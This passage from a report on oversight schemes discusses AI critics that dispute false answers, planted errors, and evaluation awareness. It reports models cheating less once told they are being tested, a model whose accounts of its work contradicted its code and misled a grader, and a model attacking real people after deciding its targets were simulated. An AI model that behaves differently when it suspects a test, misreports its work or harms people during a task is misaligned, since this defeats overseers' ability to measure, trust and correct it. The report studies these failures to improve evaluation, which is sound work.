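| Planted false answers | Critics dispute them | Critics don't dispute them | Critics don't dispute them |
| Private estimates for those answers | "Probably false" | "Probably true" | "Probably false" |
| Adding a capable critic that can fund the whole ladder | It finds little to dispute | It helps only if it sees different errors | It starts winning disputes |

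Blind critics need new tools or a colleague with different weaknesses, and larger rewards won't help them much. Silent critics can already detect the errors, so the laboratory can give one of them enough tokens to challenge alone, or fine critics during training for leaving a planted error unchallenged when their private estimate was high. The fine should depend on an estimate the critic gave before it was told about the fine, or the critic will learn to understate its estimates.

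Planted errors can make critics seem better at catching real errors than they are if the planted ones are easier to find. Suppose a proposer gives 10,000 answers and critics correctly dispute 100 of them. They also dispute 180 of 200 planted errors, which suggests that they catch 90%. An expert then checks 500 of the 9,900 undisputed answers and finds that 10 (2%) are false. At that rate, about 198 errors remain, and the critics caught only about a third of the real ones. A trial therefore needs both planted errors, to test whether critics are willing to dispute, and an expert check of undisputed answers, to estimate how many real errors critics can detect.

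### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements depend on models behaving in a trial as they do in real use, and that is becoming harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

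A model's suspicion that it is being tested spoils a measurement only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes between recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's automated review concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

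Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. FAR.AI's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when they deleted thoughts about being tested and less common when they inserted them. OpenAI also reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

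If proposers and critics in a trial of dispute bonds suspect that they are being tested, the proposers may lie less than they would in real use, and the critics may check more carefully. Both changes would make the scheme look better than it is, because the trial would understate the share of false answers that go uncorrected. Switching off the known challenger might also appear harmless, because the other critics assume that the experimenters are still watching.

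The laboratory can estimate the effect of believing a test is under way by running the same questions with and without a sentence announcing one, but the raw difference will be too small if the model was already suspicious. Suppose a critic disputes 95% of false answers when it thinks it is in a test and 60% when it doesn't, and it already suspects a test on 80% of the trial's questions. Without the announcement, it will dispute 88% of false answers. With the announcement, it will dispute 95%, only 7 points more. Dividing those 7 points by the 20% of questions on which the critic had no suspicion gives the true effect, 35 points. If the critic suspects a test on every question, the announcement changes nothing, and the laboratory cannot learn from the trial how the critic behaves in actual use.

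This correction needs an estimate of how often the model suspects a test, and a model may not write its suspicions down. A better approach is for the laboratory to plant known errors in the normal stream of outputs, with the same prompts, tools and deadlines, and measure the critics' performance there. Someone must remove the planted errors before the outputs reach a user. If models can't tell which answers are planted, they have a reason to treat every answer as a possible test. This works least well on rare, high-stakes questions, which a model may recognise as real because no laboratory would stage them.

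Graders should also check what a model did instead of relying on its account. In runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that the grader at first seemed to be wrong. If a critic claims that it ran a program and saw a leak, graders need a log of the run to check the claim.

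Bad test results deserve more trust than good ones. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same standard, a critic that doesn't challenge a planted error has failed, even if it writes that the question was probably a test.
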